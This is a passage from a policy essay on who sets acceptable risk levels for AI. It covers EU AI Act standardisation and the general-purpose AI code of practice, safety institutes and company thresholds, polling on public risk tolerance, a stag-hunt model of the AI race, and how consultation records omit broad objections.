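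Both counts could be accurate, because a consultant who works alone might be counted as independent in one and as part of industry in the other. The counts also include only people who answered the questionnaire or mentioned the committee online, and the whole group is much larger. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,000 contributing experts, including those in national bodies. Outsiders can't compare the two counts because the detailed survey results are on an internal platform.

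A headcount is a poor guide to influence. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five did the writing. Another expert had watched people from seven countries make nearly the same point, then learned that they all had the same line manager. One company's opinion can look like broad agreement if enough of its employees repeat it. Consensus rules, usually defended because they stop a minority from simply being outvoted, do little to protect people who can't afford to attend.

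The EU funds four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in all kinds of standard-setting. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses. The small-business organization leads the working group on risk and quality management. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

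None of the four has a vote, because only the national bodies can vote. At an event for standards officials in January 2026, ETUC (2026) complained that its right to give an opinion had "limited teeth." It also lacked the 34 experts needed to have one in each member body.

The Commission answers that industry understands the technology and will have to use the standards. It also rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who sells AI systems. Industry's understanding of the technology is a good reason to let a company's engineers explain how a detector works, but a much weaker reason to let them help decide how many mistakes are acceptable. They would not need to help decide that if the committee stuck to measurement.

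In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision published on November 25, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. In an earlier letter, she had raised the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition. This secrecy makes it hard to find the value judgments in a standard, because readers of the final text can't tell which alternatives the drafters rejected or who argued against them.

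### A code written by independent chairs

The EU used a different procedure for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Independent experts, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, led the drafting of a code of practice. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The first draft came out in November 2024 and the final version on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the act's rules on safety, transparency and copyright.

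This was faster than the work of JTC 21 and in some ways more open. Everyone knew who the chairs were, and people could read a draft while there was still time to change it. However, Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the companies had their own workshops with the chairs, without the other participants. Independent chairs are a safeguard against companies drafting their own rules, but having them doesn't ensure that everyone's arguments are heard equally well.

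The code's safety chapter still leaves the main trade-off to the companies. Those with the most advanced models must define levels of risk and justify how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is better than requiring no justification, since a regulator can question the reasons. But neither the independent chairs nor the hundreds of contributors set a limit on that risk on behalf of the public.

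### Testing a model and accepting its risks

Safety institutes separate testing from deciding more than standards bodies do, at least on paper. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, the same year the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both examine whether models could help with threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how easily users can bypass safeguards. Their governments set them up to test models rather than license them, and the British institute said at the outset that its evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe.

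That restraint makes sense. An institute could measure the error rates of the detector from the earlier example, but its testers' training would not equip them to decide which setting is better. The same is true of more dangerous abilities. If testers need 40 hours on average to get past a model's safeguards, experts can estimate how many criminals would persist that long and how much damage they might do, but those estimates don't settle whether the model's benefits justify the danger.

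Testers still make some value judgments when they choose which dangers to look for and, because of inductive risk, when they decide how long to keep looking. An institute that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, but never whether it encourages emotional dependence, has given the first danger priority. It could reduce the influence of its own judgments by publishing a list of what it did not test and letting outsiders request more tests.

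For now, AI companies mostly set the thresholds themselves. In their safety policies, they name abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, then judge whether a new model has those abilities. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modeled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency oversees it, and no government agency oversees the new body.

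### How much risk the public would accept

Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology." Austin replies that the vast majority of people would reject that trade-off, citing polls of Americans. In one, 86 percent would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In another, 57 percent favored immediate federal regulation, and 63 percent favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place.

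These polls are good evidence that people would give up some speed for safety. They don't show how much risk people would tolerate, because the reported questions didn't specify an amount. Someone could support independent standards and still agree with Altman's sentence, since any standard short of a ban allows some harm.

Asking for an amount is harder than it looks. Suppose people say they would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new model contributes to a disaster. If companies released 100 such models a year for ten years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be

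1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 percent. Many of the same people would presumably find that intolerable. A useful survey would therefore state the total risk over a period and explain what people would give up by choosing a lower one. Few respondents could weigh all this in a minute, so it seems a better question for a panel with several days and a chance to see how the numbers add up.

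Letting each company set its own threshold is also a problem, because every company could keep to 1 in 10,000 and the total would still be 9.5 percent. Only a body with authority over the companies could set a limit for all of them together and divide it among them.

### Evaluators, rivals and a global assembly

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that this won't be enough to end the race between companies and between governments.

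The race between AI companies can be compared to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player fears being the only one who does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each get 4 if both slow down. A company that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, its expected payoff from slowing down is 4q, which is more than the 3 it gets from racing only if q is above 75 percent. The companies therefore don't need to be forced to slow down if they have good enough reason to trust each other.

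Landemore and Tang think such trust requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness that every side finds credible. The evaluators could do the verification. But if the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, a rival company has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

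They are right about the thresholds. An honest evaluator can report that a model is below a company's limit, but a competitor in Beijing may think the limit is far too high. Better testing would not settle that disagreement. The proposal also fits the difference between measuring a risk and deciding whether to tolerate it, if evaluators do the measuring and the assembly decides.

A skeptic could question the comparison with a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and an assembly's assurances would be useless without penalties. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead isn't worth much if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. That depends on how likely ruin is, and the companies and governments that most want to race may think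 it unlikely. The disagreement is partly about this likelihood, which an assembly has no special ability to estimate.

It would also be difficult to make the assembly credible to everyone. If 100 members mirrored the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and only four from the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are. American politicians could easily dismiss the assembly's verdict for that reason. Others might doubt that members from authoritarian countries could speak freely, since they would have to go home afterward. As with any citizens' panel, the verdict would also depend a good deal on who briefed the members.

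Even a credible assembly might be ignored, as when NHS England's board let NHS Citizen lapse. The assembly would need less power in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to keep to a limit if its rivals do, because a public limit gives them all the same standard for judging one another. But somebody would still have to fund the assembly for years and persuade companies to let evaluators apply its limits. An elected legislature would have more authority in its own country, but no legislature represents both Americans and Chinese.

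A smaller trial seems possible without settling these questions first. Anthropic and OpenAI could let an outside panel set the limits for one danger, have someone else choose and pay the evaluators, and publish the results. This would make it clearer whether rivals trust such limits more than the companies' own.

### What the record of a consultation leaves out

An institution may also record its advisory panel's words in a way that makes them easy to ignore. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, call this the legibility trap. They argue that institutions favor forms of participation they can count and file, such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports. A request to adjust a system fits these categories, but an objection to deploying it at all does not, nor does an account of a long history of mistreatment that no adjustment would repair. On their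 account, such testimony can disappear from the record even when officials act in good faith.

The study examines 22 documents from three American cases. One is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The trap operated there during procurement and design, before community engagement began. Detroit held a fully documented process about a police surveillance program and changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organized against the city's facial recognition system for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted." Pandey and Saxena think that asking people to testify again and again without a real answer harms them, beyond any harm from the system itself.

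Oakland partly avoided this problem. It had one of the strongest American laws giving residents a say over surveillance technology, but the law's organizers saw that an exception for urgent circumstances would let officials evade it.

A close reading of official documents can show what a record omits, but it is weaker evidence about whether an objection influenced an official who heard it in person. Pandey and Saxena also chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the study can't show how common it is.

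Broad objections can get lost in standard-setting. JTC 21's draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments within the committee. Drafters can deal with a comment that proposes new wording for a clause, but an objection to selling a certain kind of system at all doesn't clearly belong under any clause. Similarly, a suicide attempt survivor might tell a panel that a chatbot should never scan conversations for signs of danger. If the summary records this as "concern about privacy," the company can add a consent screen and consider the matter closed.

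A company could publish such testimony in full and answer separately whether it should build the feature at all. Pandey and Saxena would probably expect this to become routine paperwork, since they argue that even legal requirements favor the kinds of participation that officials can document. Still, outsiders can't check a consultation that leaves no record. Giving the panel some power over the decision would be better protection. If its vote could stop the launch, the survivor would have to persuade the other members, and the company's summary of what she said would matter much less.
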